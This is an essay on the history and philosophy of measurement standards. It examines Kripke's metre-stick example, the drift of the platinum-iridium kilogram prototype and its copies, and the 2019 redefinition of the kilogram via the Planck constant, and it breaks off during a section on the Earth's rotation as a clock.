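Kripke describes a person who fixes the reference of "one metre" with a stick. Müller asks who did this, and when. The obvious occasion is 22 June 1799, when the makers of the first metre bar presented it at a public ceremony, but the bar was unfinished. The makers took it back to the workshop and spent another nine months polishing and revising it before they deposited it in the archive. The bar was also at the wrong temperature, because the definition specified melting ice and no report of the ceremony mentions any. Platinum expands by about nine parts in a million per degree, so on a 20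 °C day the bar would have been about 0.18 mm too long, nearly as much as its shortfall against the Earth. Müller notes that the two errors add up.

Müller also rejects a later moment, when Lenoir put the finished bar into the archive. Even if Lenoir had said "this is one metre long", he would not have founded the metric system, because a legal act did that and the instrument makers only had to make accurate instruments. Müller concludes that Kripke's contingent truth known a priori comes from a story only loosely connected with how people measured.

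This doesn't refute Kripke's reasoning. In a footnote he asks the reader to suppose that the definition by S is the only standard for the metric system, and the flame argument works as well for an imaginary stick as for a real one. But he also writes of fixing a name's reference in the way "the metric system was fixed", as if this had really happened, and Müller is right to object to that.

A legislature can fix a reference without a ceremony by specifying a bar and the conditions under which its length counts. In that case the history supports Salmon, because a legislator who votes for "the length of that bar at the temperature of melting ice" may never have seen the bar, and has almost certainly never seen it at 0 °C. Like the man who has only heard of S, he knows that the bar is a metre long at that temperature, but he may have no idea how long a metre is.

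### Half a micrometre

Kripke added the date t₀ himself to make the definition more precise. The CGPM named no such date in 1889. The "henceforth" in its declaration specifies when the bar begins to serve as the standard, not the day on which the bar's length defines the metre. The CGPM's fuller wording of 1927 gives no date either. Page and Vigoureux (1975), in *The International Bureau of Weights and Measures 1875-1975*, an English edition of the bureau's centenary history, say that the 1889 declaration defined the metre only "implicitly". That leaves some room for interpretation, but anyone who wants a date has to supply it. The best candidate is 1889, when the CGPM adopted the bar.

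Once the bar changes length, it matters whether the definition has a date. Müller reports that the bar shrank by 0.5 micrometres (0.0000005 metres), about one wavelength of green light. Under an undated definition, the bar is still 1 metre long, so the length in metres of everything that hasn't changed goes up by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.9999995. Under a dated definition, the metre remains the bar's 1889 length, and only the bar's own length in metres changes, to 0.9999995.

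| After the bar shrinks by 0.5 µm | Undated definition | Definition dated 1889 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bar | 1 m | 0.9999995 m |
| A rod that matched the bar in 1889 and hasn't changed | 1.0000005 m | 1 m |
| The quarter meridian | 5 m longer than in 1889 | No change |
| The speed of light | 150 m per second faster | No change |

The bar has physically shrunk on both definitions, so a metrologist who reports the shrinkage can accept either. He commits himself to a dated definition only if he adds that the bar is now less than a metre long.

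The figure for the shrinkage is safer as an illustration than as an established result, because the evidence for it is thinner than its exactness suggests. Müller takes it from Clusius (1963), *Zur Geschichte des Metermasses*, an article on the history of the metre, rather than from a report of the measurements. Twelve years after Clusius, Page and Vigoureux judge that the platinum-iridium alloy "fully justified the hopes put in it" for stability. The two accounts may be compatible, since a change of half a part in a million over some seventy years is very small for a metal bar. But Müller also cites Clusius for the finding that the alloy was thermodynamically unstable, which is harder to reconcile with the bureau's satisfaction.

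In *Length*, an article for NIST, Layer even holds that with a prototype there is "no method to detect a change in its value". This is true if people can consult only the prototype. In practice the bureau had copies of the bar, and from 1895 metrologists also had measurements of the wavelengths of cadmium light. They could therefore discover that the bar no longer agreed with the copies or the wavelengths, and then judge which had changed.

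A dated definition gives metrologists more to judge. In 1950, a metrologist who accepted the undated definition could find the metre by going to the bar at Sèvres. If he accepted a definition dated 1889, he needed to know the bar's length sixty-one years earlier. Its present length was only one piece of evidence for that, along with the copies and the cadmium light, so he had to treat the bar as a realisation of the metre, with a margin of error like any other.

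Kripke's definition allows S's length to change over time, but we can't be wrong that S is one metre long at t₀. The heated stick example shows that S could have had a different length at t₀, not that anyone could have been mistaken in calling it a metre. If we learned that somebody did warm S just before t₀, we would conclude that "one metre" has referred to the warm length all along, and that S was one metre long at t₀.

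A mistake at t₀ is possible only if people have another way to specify the length they mean, as Herschel had when he judged the first bar by the meridian.

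## How the kilogram prototype was found to drift

The kilogram, like the metre, was originally meant to match something in nature, in this case the mass of a litre of water at its densest. At the end of the eighteenth century, French makers produced a platinum cylinder, the Kilogramme des Archives, to embody it. *The SI unit of mass* (Davis, 2003) gives the maximum density of the water later used at the bureau in Sèvres as 999.972 kg per cubic metre. A litre of that water is 28 milligrams short of a kilogram, so the unit was slightly too heavy from the start. The next prototype, like the metre's, copied the old one instead of correcting it.

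Although the new prototype and its copies were made to stay the same, their masses slowly diverged by about 50 micrograms (µg, millionths of a gram) in a century. This discrepancy was more than 500 times smaller than the earlier one, but it caused metrologists far more trouble.

### The cylinder and its copies

The International Prototype of the Kilogram (IPK), which defined the kilogram from 1889 to 2019, is a cylinder about 39 mm high and 39 mm across, made of the same platinum-iridium alloy as the metre bar. Metrologists weighed three cylinders from a trial batch against the Kilogramme des Archives and chose the one whose measured mass was identical. The comparison required a correction of about 2.7 mg because the old cylinder was less dense and so displaced more air. This made the match uncertain, since nobody had ever measured the old cylinder's volume by weighing it in water. In 1939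 the bureau also found that the old cylinder had lost about 430 µg in 58 years. Davis points out that nobody knows how much it had already lost before 1880.

The makers then produced forty more cylinders, each within a milligram of the IPK. Around thirty went to member states by lot as *national prototypes*. The IPK stayed in a vault with its *official copies*, of which there were two at first and six from 1939. Opening the vault required three keys, held by the bureau's director, the president of its supervising committee and the French national archives. A copy doesn't need a mass of exactly one kilogram, as long as its difference from one kilogram stays constant. Official copy No. 7, for example, is about half a milligram light.

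The kilogram was defined only as the mass of the IPK. The definition specified no date, so according to NIST's *Kilogram* the IPK's mass was always exactly 1 kg, even if it gained or lost mass. The definition also left open whether dirt counted. Contamination from the air sticks to the metal, and by 1988 the IPK had gone 42 years without being washed and had picked up roughly 60 µg, more than the whole drift that metrologists were trying to detect. In 1989 the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), which supervises the bureau, decided that "the mass of the IPK" meant its mass just after the bureau's own cleaning procedure, which consists of rubbing the cylinder with a chamois leather soaked in solvent and then washing it with steam. The metre bar had a condition of this kind, the temperature of melting ice, from the beginning, whereas the kilogram went a hundred years without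 one.

### Three verifications

The treaty that founded the bureau required it to compare the national standards with the prototypes from time to time. The bureau did so for the kilogram in 1899–1911, 1939–1953 and 1988–1992.

The IPK stayed in its vault throughout the first verification. The bureau compared 25 other cylinders with the average of a group that agreed closely with one another. One was badly damaged, and only two of the rest had changed by as much as 50 µg. In 1927 Charles-Édouard Guillaume extrapolated from the results so far and concluded that the kilogram would be stable to one part in a hundred million, or 10 µg, for ten thousand years.

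In 1939, a comparison with its official copies first suggested that the IPK might have lost some tens of micrograms. The war interrupted the work. In 1946 the bureau washed all the cylinders before weighing them again, but didn't measure how much the washing had removed. The loss was less apparent in the new weighings, though still possible. The metrologist in charge wondered about the IPK's storage. It sat under three glass bells and the copies under two, because in 1889 the bureau had used the third bell to keep the IPK in a partial vacuum, an experiment it never repeated.

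Girard's *The procedure for cleaning and washing platinum-iridium kilogram prototypes* (1990) reports that the bureau had used the IPK only in 1888, 1939, 1946 and 1988–1989. Girard also ran the third verification and described it in BIPM's *Report of the 5th Meeting* (1993). All thirty-four countries that owned a platinum-iridium prototype sent one to Sèvres for it.

The balance had a single pan and a fixed counterweight. A carousel lowered one cylinder at a time onto the pan. To compare cylinders A and B, the operators recorded where the beam came to rest with A on the pan, then with B, then with each of them plus a 3 mg weight, and finally with A again. They used the readings with the 3 mg weight to work out how many micrograms one scale division represented. They then repeated the comparison with A and B exchanged, because an earlier study had shown that the order could affect the result.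 Since both cylinders were balanced against the same counterweight, its mass cancels out, leaving the difference between A and B.

To limit wear on the IPK, the bureau brought it out only three times and used two official copies, Nos. 8(41) and 32, as intermediaries. (No. 8 was engraved 41 by mistake.) Both copies lost significant mass over the three years. Girard corrected for this by assuming that they lost the same amount with each use, and doubts about this assumption account for most of the final uncertainty of 2.3 µg.

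These are the changes in the official copies relative to the IPK, in micrograms:

| Official copy | 1889 to 1946 | 1946 to 1989–92 | Whole period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K1 | −29 | +37 | +8 |
| No. 7 | +31 | +18 | +49 |
| No. 8(41) | +40 | +21 | +61 |
| No. 32 | +37 | +32 | +69 |
| No. 43 | not yet made | +24 | |
| No. 47 | not yet made | −2 | |

The four copies with a value from 1889 had gained 47 µg on average, which is the source of the usual figure of about 50 µg in a century. But the copies varied widely. K1's mass had barely changed, and No. 47's hadn't changed since 1946, to within the uncertainty. The national prototypes varied even more. Sweden's had gained 2 µg since 1889, Switzerland's 59 and Finland's 132, while Britain's had lost 17. Davis counts 22 gains among 27 cylinders outside the vault, and two of the five that lost mass had obvious damage.

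The early figures are also less reliable than the later ones. The 1889 certificates accounted for the scatter between weighings but generally omitted other sources of error, and the second verification reported no uncertainties.

### What differences leave open

Every number in the table is a difference from the IPK. When another metrologist asked Girard to explain the changes, he replied that they were relative and that nobody knew the absolute changes.

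A small invented example shows how much this leaves open. Suppose that a prototype P and two copies, A and B, start with equal masses. Fifty years later, A is 50 µg heavier than P, and B is 60 µg heavier than P. Here are four histories that would produce those readings:

| | Change in P | Change in A | Change in B | A − P | B − P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The copies gained | 0 | +50 | +60 | 50 | 60 |
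| The prototype lost | −50 | 0 | +10 | 50 | 60 |
| Some of each | −30 | +20 | +30 | 50 | 60 |
| Everything gained | +1,000 | +1,050 | +1,060 | 50 | 60 |

Weighing A against B doesn't help, because the result has to be 10 µg in all four cases. Each row comes from the first by adding the same amount to all three changes, and a balance can't detect that amount. If the masses are *m*₀ for the prototype and *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on for the copies, then for any amount *c*

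(*m*₁ + *c*) − (*m*₀ + *c*) = *m*₁ − *m*₀

The IPK and its six official copies make 21 pairs, but only six of the mass differences are independent, since the rest follow by subtraction. Six differences can't determine seven masses, and more weighing only makes the differences more precise. When the bureau repeated the exercise in 2014, it used 840 equations and still had to add the condition that the mass of the washed IPK was exactly 1 kg.

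If P defines the kilogram, the first row is true by convention. But the metrologists wanted to know which lumps of metal had gained or lost material, and that can't be determined from the convention. CIPM's *Monitoring the stability of the international prototype of the kilogram* (1993) acknowledged the "fundamental impossibility" of drawing definite conclusions from the third verification about the long-term stability of the IPK and its copies.

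### Six against one

If most of the copies have diverged in mass from the IPK in the same direction, this may suggest that the IPK itself changed. A single change in the IPK would explain the pattern, whereas otherwise several copies must have changed in similar ways by coincidence.

This reasoning can be made exact. Suppose that each of the seven cylinders drifts independently, that gains and losses are equally likely, and that the typical size of the drift, σ, is the same for all (with a bell-shaped distribution). Suppose also that the six copies have gained an average of *D* on the prototype. The most probable history is then the one in which the squares of the seven changes add up to the smallest total, and in that history the prototype has lost

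*D* × 6/7

If *D* is 50 µg, the prototype lost 43 µg and the copies gained 7 µg on average. So if the cylinders change independently, comparing six copies with one prototype does favour attributing most of the difference to the prototype.

Now suppose that the copies also share a drift of typical size τ that doesn't affect the prototype. Perhaps they come from a different batch of metal, for example. The prototype's expected part of the divergence falls to

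*D* × σ² ÷ (σ² + τ² + σ²/6)

If τ is as large as σ, this comes to 6/13 of *D*, or 23 µg out of 50, so the difference is split almost evenly between the prototype and its copies. Adding more copies hardly helps, because they would share the same drift. A drift shared by all seven cylinders doesn't appear in the formula, so no number of copies could reveal it.

The official copies were far from independent, because they sat in the same safe as the IPK, in the same air, and the bureau cleaned them by the same method. Their metal also has a common history. K1 dates from the same time as the IPK and stayed closest to it. If the IPK alone had lost 50 µg, K1 should have appeared to gain 50 µg like the others, but it appeared to gain only 8 µg. Either K1 lost nearly as much as the IPK, or both held steady while the later copies gained. Among the cylinders with a value from 1889, the split is therefore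 closer to three against two, with K1 grouped with the IPK, than to six against one.

The national prototypes are better evidence in one respect, because they spent the century in different buildings around the world. This makes it hard to attribute the whole divergence to the safe at Sèvres. Prototype No. 34, which belongs to the French Academy of Sciences, sat unused in its travelling case from 1961 until the third verification, yet it had gained 27 µg relative to the IPK since 1950. But No. 34 and the other early national prototypes came from the second order of alloy, not the trial batch that produced the IPK, so a difference in alloy might explain some of the divergence.

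Between the second and third verifications, the older national prototypes in Girard's report gained about 15 µg on average, excluding three damaged ones and the erratic Finnish one, while those made between the first and second verifications gained about 35 µg. A loss by the IPK would have raised both averages equally, so it can't explain the 20 µg gap. At least some of the change must have been in the copies. NIST thinks it most likely that the copies gained mass and the IPK lost it. This comparison is consistent with that view but can't show that the IPK lost any mass.

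### Suspected causes

Knowing the cause would help establish the direction of the drift, because wear removes metal and contamination adds material. At the 1993 meeting where Girard presented his results, the bureau's director, Terry Quinn, reviewed possible causes. Washing removes most surface dirt, but mercury, which was common in laboratories, is hard to remove. Gas can also leave the metal or diffuse into it. An American delegate, Charles Tilford, suggested that the oldest cylinders might contain more gas because the method of manufacture had changed. If that gas escaped, the IPK and K1 would lose mass together, which would explain why their masses stayed so close.

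The copies were used more than the IPK, so wear during weighing should have made them lighter relative to it, but they became heavier. Washing does not seem to strip metal from the surface either, since the bureau found that a third wash removed almost nothing.

Ten years after the meeting, Davis wrote that nobody had proposed a plausible mechanism by which the copies would steadily gain mass or the IPK would lose it. He added that the whole group might be drifting together, although electrical measurements, which offered an independent check, had shown no sign of it.

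### The trend that stopped

The bureau took the IPK out again in 2014. Metrologists were preparing to replace it with a definition based on a constant of nature, and they needed to measure that constant using the kilogram as the IPK still defined it.

Weighing was now much more precise, and repeated weighings of the same cylinder typically differed by only 0.4 µg. Two rounds of cleaning removed 16.8 µg from the IPK. The average for the IPK and its six official copies was 15 µg, with little variation between them. Nobody had cleaned them for 22 years, so they had gained less than a microgram of dirt a year on average.

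A drift of 50 µg per century would have added roughly 10 µg to the gap between the IPK and its copies since the third verification. Instead, the copies had lost an average of 1 µg. No. 32 changed the most, losing 6 µg, and the uncertainty was about 3 µg. Prototype No. 34, which had spent those years at the Academy in Paris, was within 1 µg of its earlier value. Stock (2015), in *Calibration campaign in anticipation of the kg redefinition*, concluded that the IPK and its official copies had behaved as a consistent set and that the long-term drift was "not confirmed".

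This result doesn't show that the earlier divergence was a mistake, because the four oldest copies were still about 46 µg heavier relative to the IPK than in 1889. The gap had stopped growing but hadn't closed. A physical process, such as gas slowly escaping from the metal, may have ended, or some of the gap may come from the older measurements, which differed in their methods of cleaning and weighing. The common statement that the IPK was losing 50 µg a century goes beyond the evidence, since nobody had shown that the IPK was changing rather than its copies, and the change didn't continue.

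Agreement among the seven cylinders does not prove that they were stable, because they would also have agreed if each had lost 30 µg.

### Thirty-five micrograms

Something like this had happened to a different set of cylinders at the bureau. After 1992 the IPK and its official copies went back into the safe, and the bureau calibrated other countries' kilograms with about ten *working standards*, which metrologists compared with one another. When some of them changed relative to the average, the bureau assigned them new values based on the ones that seemed most stable. In 2013 it estimated the uncertainty of the resulting unit at 7 µg.

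The comparison with the IPK in 2014 showed that this unit was off by 35 µg, five times the estimated uncertainty. Every working standard had lost between 18 and 88 µg. According to Stock, the bureau had noticed the working standards drifting apart, but without the IPK for comparison, it hadn't noticed that they were all drifting in the same direction. The masses on the calibration certificates had therefore been too high. A working standard that had become lighter was still assigned nearly its old value, so anything that balanced it appeared heavier than it was.

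Although these measurements also show only differences, there are good reasons to think that the working standards had lost mass, rather than that the IPK had gained 35 µg. The official copies and No. 34 had stayed stable in mass relative to the IPK, even though No. 34 was stored elsewhere. The working standards that the bureau had used most often had also lost the most, as wear would cause. If the IPK had gained mass, all the working standards would have appeared to lose the same amount, regardless of use. The older divergence between the IPK and its copies never showed such a clear pattern.

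The practical effects were modest. CIPM (2015) noted that national laboratories' stated capabilities for calibrating a one-kilogram mass ranged from 28 µg to 1,850 µg, so only the best laboratories could have been noticeably affected. But the bureau had to update the certificates it had issued from 2003 to 2013. The CIPM also asked laboratories to correct their measurements of the constant on which the new definition of the kilogram would depend, and to consider which of their customers to inform.

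For more than twenty years, the official definition referred to a cylinder in a safe, while everyday measurement depended on a set of worn working standards. The bureau left the prototype in the safe because each weighing risked wearing it. But the longer it stayed there, the longer an error in the working standards could go unnoticed.

The bureau changed its routine in 2015. Stock (2021), in *Overview of mass calibration work and maintenance of BIPM working standards*, describes the new system, which has far fewer weighings overall and reserves some standards for regular use, others for limited use and others for exceptional use only. Because the standards no longer all wear at the same rate, wear now shows up as a difference between those used more and those used less.

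This works for wear because metrologists can control how often they use a cylinder, but they can't control a change that affects all platinum-iridium cylinders equally, whether or not anyone uses them. The working standards could be wrong by 35 µg because metrologists could correct them against the IPK, but they had nothing in the safe to correct the IPK against. To find out whether it had changed, they needed a comparator that wasn't another cylinder, and in 1993 the CIPM had already urged laboratories to develop one.

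## The 2019 redefinition of the kilogram

Metrologists chose the Planck constant, *h*, which relates a photon's energy to its frequency, as the comparator. They first measured *h* using the International Prototype of the Kilogram (IPK) as their standard of mass. Since 20 May 2019, a fixed value of *h* has defined the kilogram, so metrologists now have to measure the IPK's mass.

The Planck constant, *h*, comes from quantum physics, but it can define a unit of mass because its own unit, kg·m²/s, includes the kilogram. Planck's equation *E* = *hν* and Einstein's *E* = *mc*² together give *mc*² = *hν*, so every mass corresponds to a frequency. The metre and the second have their own definitions, so once people agree on a numerical value for *h* in kg·m²/s, the size of the kilogram is fixed.

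Experiments that link the Planck constant, *h*, to a piece of metal give only the ratio of *h* to the metal's mass. Before 2019 the mass of the International Prototype of the Kilogram (IPK) was 1 kg by definition, so the ratio gave a value for *h*. Bettin, Fujii and colleagues (2013), in *Precision measurements of the Planck and Avogadro constants*, call the IPK's mass "a sui generis type of fundamental constant", because the values of all other masses and energies depended on it.

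### The Kibble balance

One way to measure the ratio is with a Kibble balance, which the physicist Bryan Kibble invented. BIPM's *Mise en pratique for the definition of the kilogram in the SI* (2021), the official guide to realising the unit, describes how it works. A coil of wire hangs from the balance in a magnetic field. The operators put a mass *m* on the balance and run a current *I* through the coil until the magnetic force holds the weight up:

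*m g* = *I B l*

Here *g* is the local acceleration of gravity, *B* the strength of the field and *l* the length of the wire. *B* and *l* are hard to measure well, so the operators use the same coil a second time. They move it through the field at a speed *v* and record the voltage *U* that this produces:

*U* = *v B l*

Combining the two equations gets rid of *B* and *l*:

*m g v* = *I U*

The left side of the equation is a mechanical power and the right side is an electrical one. Neither power exists in the apparatus, because the current and the voltage are measured in different stages of the experiment.

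The Planck constant comes in on the electrical side. A Josephson device, a superconducting circuit exposed to microwaves of frequency *f*, produces a voltage that is a whole-number multiple of *hf*/2*e*, where *e* is the charge of the electron. The quantum Hall effect provides a resistance equal to *h*/*e*² divided by a whole number. If the operators measure the voltage and the current against these, *e* cancels out and

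*m* = *h* × *n f* ² ÷ (4 *g v*)

where *n* is the product of three known whole numbers. Apart from *h*, everything on the right is a count, a frequency, a speed or an acceleration, so the operators need standards of length and time but no standard of mass. If they know *m*, they can solve for *h*. If they know *h*, they can solve for *m*.

### Counting atoms in a sphere

The other method is to count the atoms in a crystal and multiply by the mass of one atom. Silicon suits this because the electronics industry knows how to grow large, nearly perfect crystals of it. The atoms sit in a regular lattice of cubic cells with eight atoms to a cell, so a crystal of volume *V* with cells of side *a* contains

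*N* = 8*V* ÷ *a*³

atoms. The crystal is a sphere because a sphere has no edges to chip and its volume follows from its diameter. Bettin and colleagues give a volume of about 431 cm³ and a cell volume of about 0.160 cubic nanometres, which makes roughly 2.15 × 10²⁵ atoms. To get the volume right to one part in a hundred million, metrologists have to measure a diameter of 93.7 mm to within 0.3 nanometres, about the distance between atoms. They also have to correct for the layer of oxide on the surface, for impurities and for empty places in the lattice. Natural silicon is a mixture of three isotopes, and nobody could measure the proportions accurately enough, so the laboratories had a crystal made from material that was more than 99.995% silicon-28.

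Physicists also have to derive the mass of a single atom from *h* without using a metal kilogram. They do this by measuring how fast an atom recoils when it absorbs a photon. If the atom has mass *m*, the photon has wavelength *λ* and the recoil speed is *u*, then *h*/*m* = *λu*. Physicists have measured this recoil for caesium and rubidium, and they know the relative masses of atoms extremely well, so they can calculate *h*/*m* for silicon. The total mass of the sphere's *N* atoms is then *h* × *N* × (mass of a silicon atom ÷ *h*). Before 2019 the laboratories ran this calculation backwards too, weighing the sphere against cylinders traceable to the IPK to work out *h*.

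### Agreement between the methods

The CCM, the committee that advises on mass standards, would not support a new definition until at least three independent experiments, including both Kibble balances and silicon spheres, gave consistent values of *h*. Each uncertainty had to be equivalent to 50 µg or less in a kilogram, and at least one had to be 20 µg or less.

Results from two kinds of experiment are better evidence than many results from one kind, because experiments of the same kind can share an error. Six copies from one safe couldn't settle the history of the IPK for the same reason. Every Kibble balance relies on the formulas for the Josephson and quantum Hall effects, so if either formula were slightly wrong, all the balances would be wrong too. *Stepwise redefinition of the SI base units* (2012) proposed waiting to fix the value of *h* until physicists had tested the formulas more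 accurately. The silicon spheres provide such a test, since counting their atoms doesn't depend on either formula.

The methods disagreed for years, and around 2005 their results differed by nearly a milligram per kilogram. In 2013 Bettin and colleagues reported a spread of up to 260 µg and concluded that at least one experiment contained an error. One known problem was a thin film of nickel, copper and zinc on the spheres, which the laboratories later etched and polished away.

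According to NIST, laboratories had until 1 July 2017 to submit their measurements, and the results still did not fully agree by then. Stock and Davidson (2026), in *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram*, recall that the eight results for *h* were statistically inconsistent, with differences of up to four standard uncertainties. The two results that differed most would have given masses 71 µg apart for the same kilogram weight. The task group that combined the results multiplied every laboratory's uncertainty by 1.7, which made the results compatible while leaving them precise enough to meet the CCM's conditions. The CCM admitted that the most precise results failed the standard test of consistency. Its stated reason for going ahead, quoted by Stock (2021) in *Update from CCM WG-M*, was that the combined value would be suitable "for even the most demanding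 applications".

The laboratories agreed closely enough for the people who use kilograms, but less closely than their stated uncertainties implied they should. Accepting this level of agreement seems defensible, because the uncertainties were already tiny. It also meant that the disagreement would remain after the redefinition.

### Continuity and the vote

Nothing in physics requires the number 6.62607015. If the CGPM had set *h* at exactly 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ kg·m²/s, the new kilogram would have been just as stable and usable, but about 4 grams heavier than the old one, and every scale and price list in the world would have needed changing. To keep the kilogram the same, the CGPM needed a value of *h* that could only be found by measuring it in terms of the IPK, which is why the 2014 weighings were done.

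The CGPM did accept a discontinuity in electrical measurements. Since 1990, electrical laboratories had used agreed values for the Josephson and quantum Hall effects that didn't quite match the official units. BIPM's *Frequently Asked Questions about the revision of the SI* (2019) explains that the reform ended this arrangement but caused a single jump of 0.1 parts per million in voltage values. That is ten times the uncertainty in matching the new kilogram to the old one.

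Measurements could show that a value of *h* matched the IPK, but making that value the definition took a vote, which the member states held at Versailles on 16 November 2018. According to NIST's *Historic Vote Ties Kilogram and Other Units to Natural Constants*, 54 countries voted, and Leicester (2018), in *Take a weight off*, reports that the vote was unanimous. The resolution of the CGPM (2018) fixes *h* at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ J·s (equivalently, kg·m²/s) and abolishes the 1889 definition. An appendix states that the IPK's mass is still 1 kg, but with a relative uncertainty of one part in a hundred million, and that its mass will be determined by experiment from then on.

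| | Until 19 May 2019 | From 20 May 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mass of the IPK | Exactly 1 kg | 1 kg, uncertain by 10 µg |
| Planck constant | Measured, uncertain by 1 part in 100 million | Exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ J·s |

The redefinition moved the uncertainty from *h* to the IPK without reducing it. Certificates traceable to the IPK kept their mass values, but the uncertainty on each had to include the extra 10 µg. The laboratory work did not change, and the same Kibble balance readings that gave a value for *h* on 19 May gave the mass of the object on the pan a day later. This fits Wittgenstein's point about the metre bar well, since *h* replaced the IPK as the defining standard without either of them changing.

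### The consensus value

Under the old definition, every kilogram traced back to one cylinder at Sèvres. Now any laboratory with a Kibble balance or a silicon sphere can in principle realise the kilogram for itself. But the experiments still disagreed when the definition changed, so the mass on a certificate would have depended on which country issued it. The CCM therefore asked the laboratories to calibrate customers' weights from a shared average, the *consensus value*, until the experiments agreed.

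The consensus value is the plain average of the last three periodic comparisons (Stock, Davidson and Fang, 2022, *Dissemination of the kilogram following its redefinition*). In each comparison, every laboratory uses its own experiment to determine the mass of one or two 1 kg weights and sends them to Sèvres, where the bureau weighs them all against its working standards. The bureau calibrated those standards against the IPK in 2014, so it can express the combined result as an offset from the old kilogram. Before there were three comparisons, the CCM filled the gaps with the 2014 weighing of the IPK, which counted as an offset of zero, and a trial comparison in 2016.

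| In force from | Results in the average (µg) | Mass of the IPK | Standard uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 May 2019 | None | 1 kg | 10 µg |
| 1 February 2021 | 0 (2014), +12 (2016), −19 (2019) | 1 kg − 2 µg | 20 µg |
| 1 March 2023 | +12 (2016), −19 (2019), −15 (2021) | 1 kg − 7 µg | 20 µg |
| 1 March 2026 | −19 (2019), −15 (2021), −11 (2024) | 1 kg − 12 µg | 20 µg |

The last average was −15 µg. BIPM's *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2026* (2026) explains that a review limited the change to 5 µg so that the world's mass values wouldn't change abruptly as experiments improved and laboratories joined or left. A national laboratory that had kept its values from the old definition would now subtract 12 µg from each. The uncertainty of 20 µg is also partly a policy choice. The uncertainties of the three results would give 4.7 µg for their average, but the CCM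 chose a figure typical of a well-developed experiment.

The shift in the last row is smaller than its uncertainty, so it doesn't show that the IPK lost metal over the past century. The separate comparisons also rose, from −19 to −15 to −11, and the consensus value fell only because the older results of 0 and +12 dropped out of the average. BIPM's *Guide to the Consensus Value of the kilogram* (2025) attributes the changes to the experiments alone, since the bureau corrects for wear and dirt on its working standards.

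Even a much more precise result couldn't show whether the IPK's mass changed between 1889 and 2014, because metrologists matched *h* to the cylinder as it was in 2014. If it had lost 50 µg by then, the new kilogram is 50 µg lighter than the kilogram of 1889, and comparing the IPK with the new kilogram wouldn't reveal the loss. Such a comparison can detect only changes since 2014. The bureau keeps the IPK and its official copies under the same conditions as before, partly so that metrologists can track any later changes.

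The experiments have been converging. Stock, Conceição and colleagues (2026) found in *Key comparison of kilogram realizations* that the ten laboratories' results in the third comparison were consistent overall. The gap between the Canadian Kibble balance and the German silicon spheres, two of the most precise experiments, shrank from 50 µg in 2021 to 28 µg. The American Kibble balance was within 4 µg of the German spheres, so the difference in method alone doesn't explain the remaining disagreement. Two weights from the Chinese laboratory gave results 195 µg apart, and when nobody could find the reason, the laboratory and the bureau agreed to leave one of them out.

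The CCM will drop the consensus value when at least five experiments, using both methods, have agreed with the reference value in two consecutive comparisons, and at least three of the five have uncertainties of 20 µg or less. Only three of the ten experiments in the latest comparison were that precise. One of them, the Canadian balance, was 20.2 µg above the reference value, just outside its margin of two standard uncertainties (19.8 µg).

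### Whether the new kilogram can be wrong

BIPM's FAQ includes the question of what happens if the chosen value of *h* turns out to be wrong. The value of *h* is a feature of nature, so nobody chose it. The CGPM chose only the number in front of the unit, which set the size of the unit. If later experiments seem to call for a different number, they show that the IPK's mass isn't exactly 1 kg.

The defined value of the Planck constant, 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ J s, can't be false, any more than the 1799 bar could be other than a metre long while it defined the metre. But it could still have been in error when it was adopted, because it was chosen to match the mass of the International Prototype of the Kilogram (IPK). If the 2026 consensus value is correct and the IPK hasn't changed since 2014, the new kilogram is 12 µg too heavy. Herschel found the same kind of fault in the metre bar, though it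 was some 16,000 times larger in proportion. Metrologists will presumably deal with the kilogram's error as they did with the metre's, by leaving the definition alone and correcting the figure for the old standard.

Realisations can be wrong in the ordinary sense, as the Chinese weight probably was. The consensus value can be wrong too, although the bureau's guide describes it as equal to one kilogram "by definition". For a customer who wants a weight calibrated this year, the consensus value works like the shared length in Law's majority system. But if all ten laboratories had made the same mistake, their average would differ from the kilogram that *h* defines, and a better experiment could reveal the error.

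Drift is harder to assess. BIPM is "certain" that *h* is a true invariant. Measurement can't prove this, though physicists have good reason to believe it. If *h* never changes, it makes no difference whether the definition refers to *h* today or *h* in 2019. If *h* did change, its official number would stay the same, but the ratio of *h* to the mass of an atom might change, and the recoil experiments could detect that. Physicists would then have to decide whether *h* or the atoms had changed, much as the bureau had to decide between the IPK and its copies.

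The choice of *h* could also prove unfit for purpose, and some critics expected it to. *Comments on redefinition of SI units based on fundamental physical constants* (2011) objected that a kilogram based on *h* would depend on the Kibble balance, a complicated machine with many sources of error, and preferred a definition by a fixed number of atoms. This objection fails as an argument about the definition, because the definition prescribes no method and laboratories already realise it with silicon spheres. BIPM adds that fixing *h* also made the standards for voltage and resistance exact, which a definition by the mass of an atom would not have done.

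But the critics had a point about practice. In 2015 the bureau could calibrate a national laboratory's kilogram against the IPK with an uncertainty of 3.5 µg. By 2022, as Stock and colleagues report, the uncertainty was 21 µg, nearly all of it from the consensus value. So far, the most precise weighings are therefore more uncertain in kilograms under the new standard than under the old one. Metrologists accepted that in exchange for a unit that doesn't depend on the condition of one cylinder, and few customers need an uncertainty below 20 µg. If the experiments stopped improving, or some other constant proved much easier to use, the CGPM could replace *h* as it replaced the krypton lamp, without anyone having found a mistake in the number.

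## Correcting a standard without a better one

Metrologists replaced the kilogram cylinder with the Planck constant, which they had good reason to think was more stable. In two older cases, people found fault with a standard before they had a better one. Astronomers discovered that the Earth rotates irregularly while they were still setting their clocks by its rotation, and the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault showed that mercury thermometers were unreliable before anyone had a true scale of temperature.

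### The Earth as a clock

Until 1956 the second was 1/86,400 of the mean solar day, the average time from one noon to the next. This definition was undated, so if the Earth's rotation slowed, the day and the second grew longer together, and nobody could detect the change by counting the seconds in a day.

Astronomers detected irregularities in the Earth's rotation by tracking the Moon and planets. They used Newton's law of gravitation to calculate where each body should be at any time, and they took the time from the Earth's rotation. By the early twentieth century, the Moon had departed from its calculated position in ways the theory couldn't explain. The fault might lie in the theory or in the clock, and observations of one body can't settle which, because some adjustment of the time will always bring a single body back to its calculated position.

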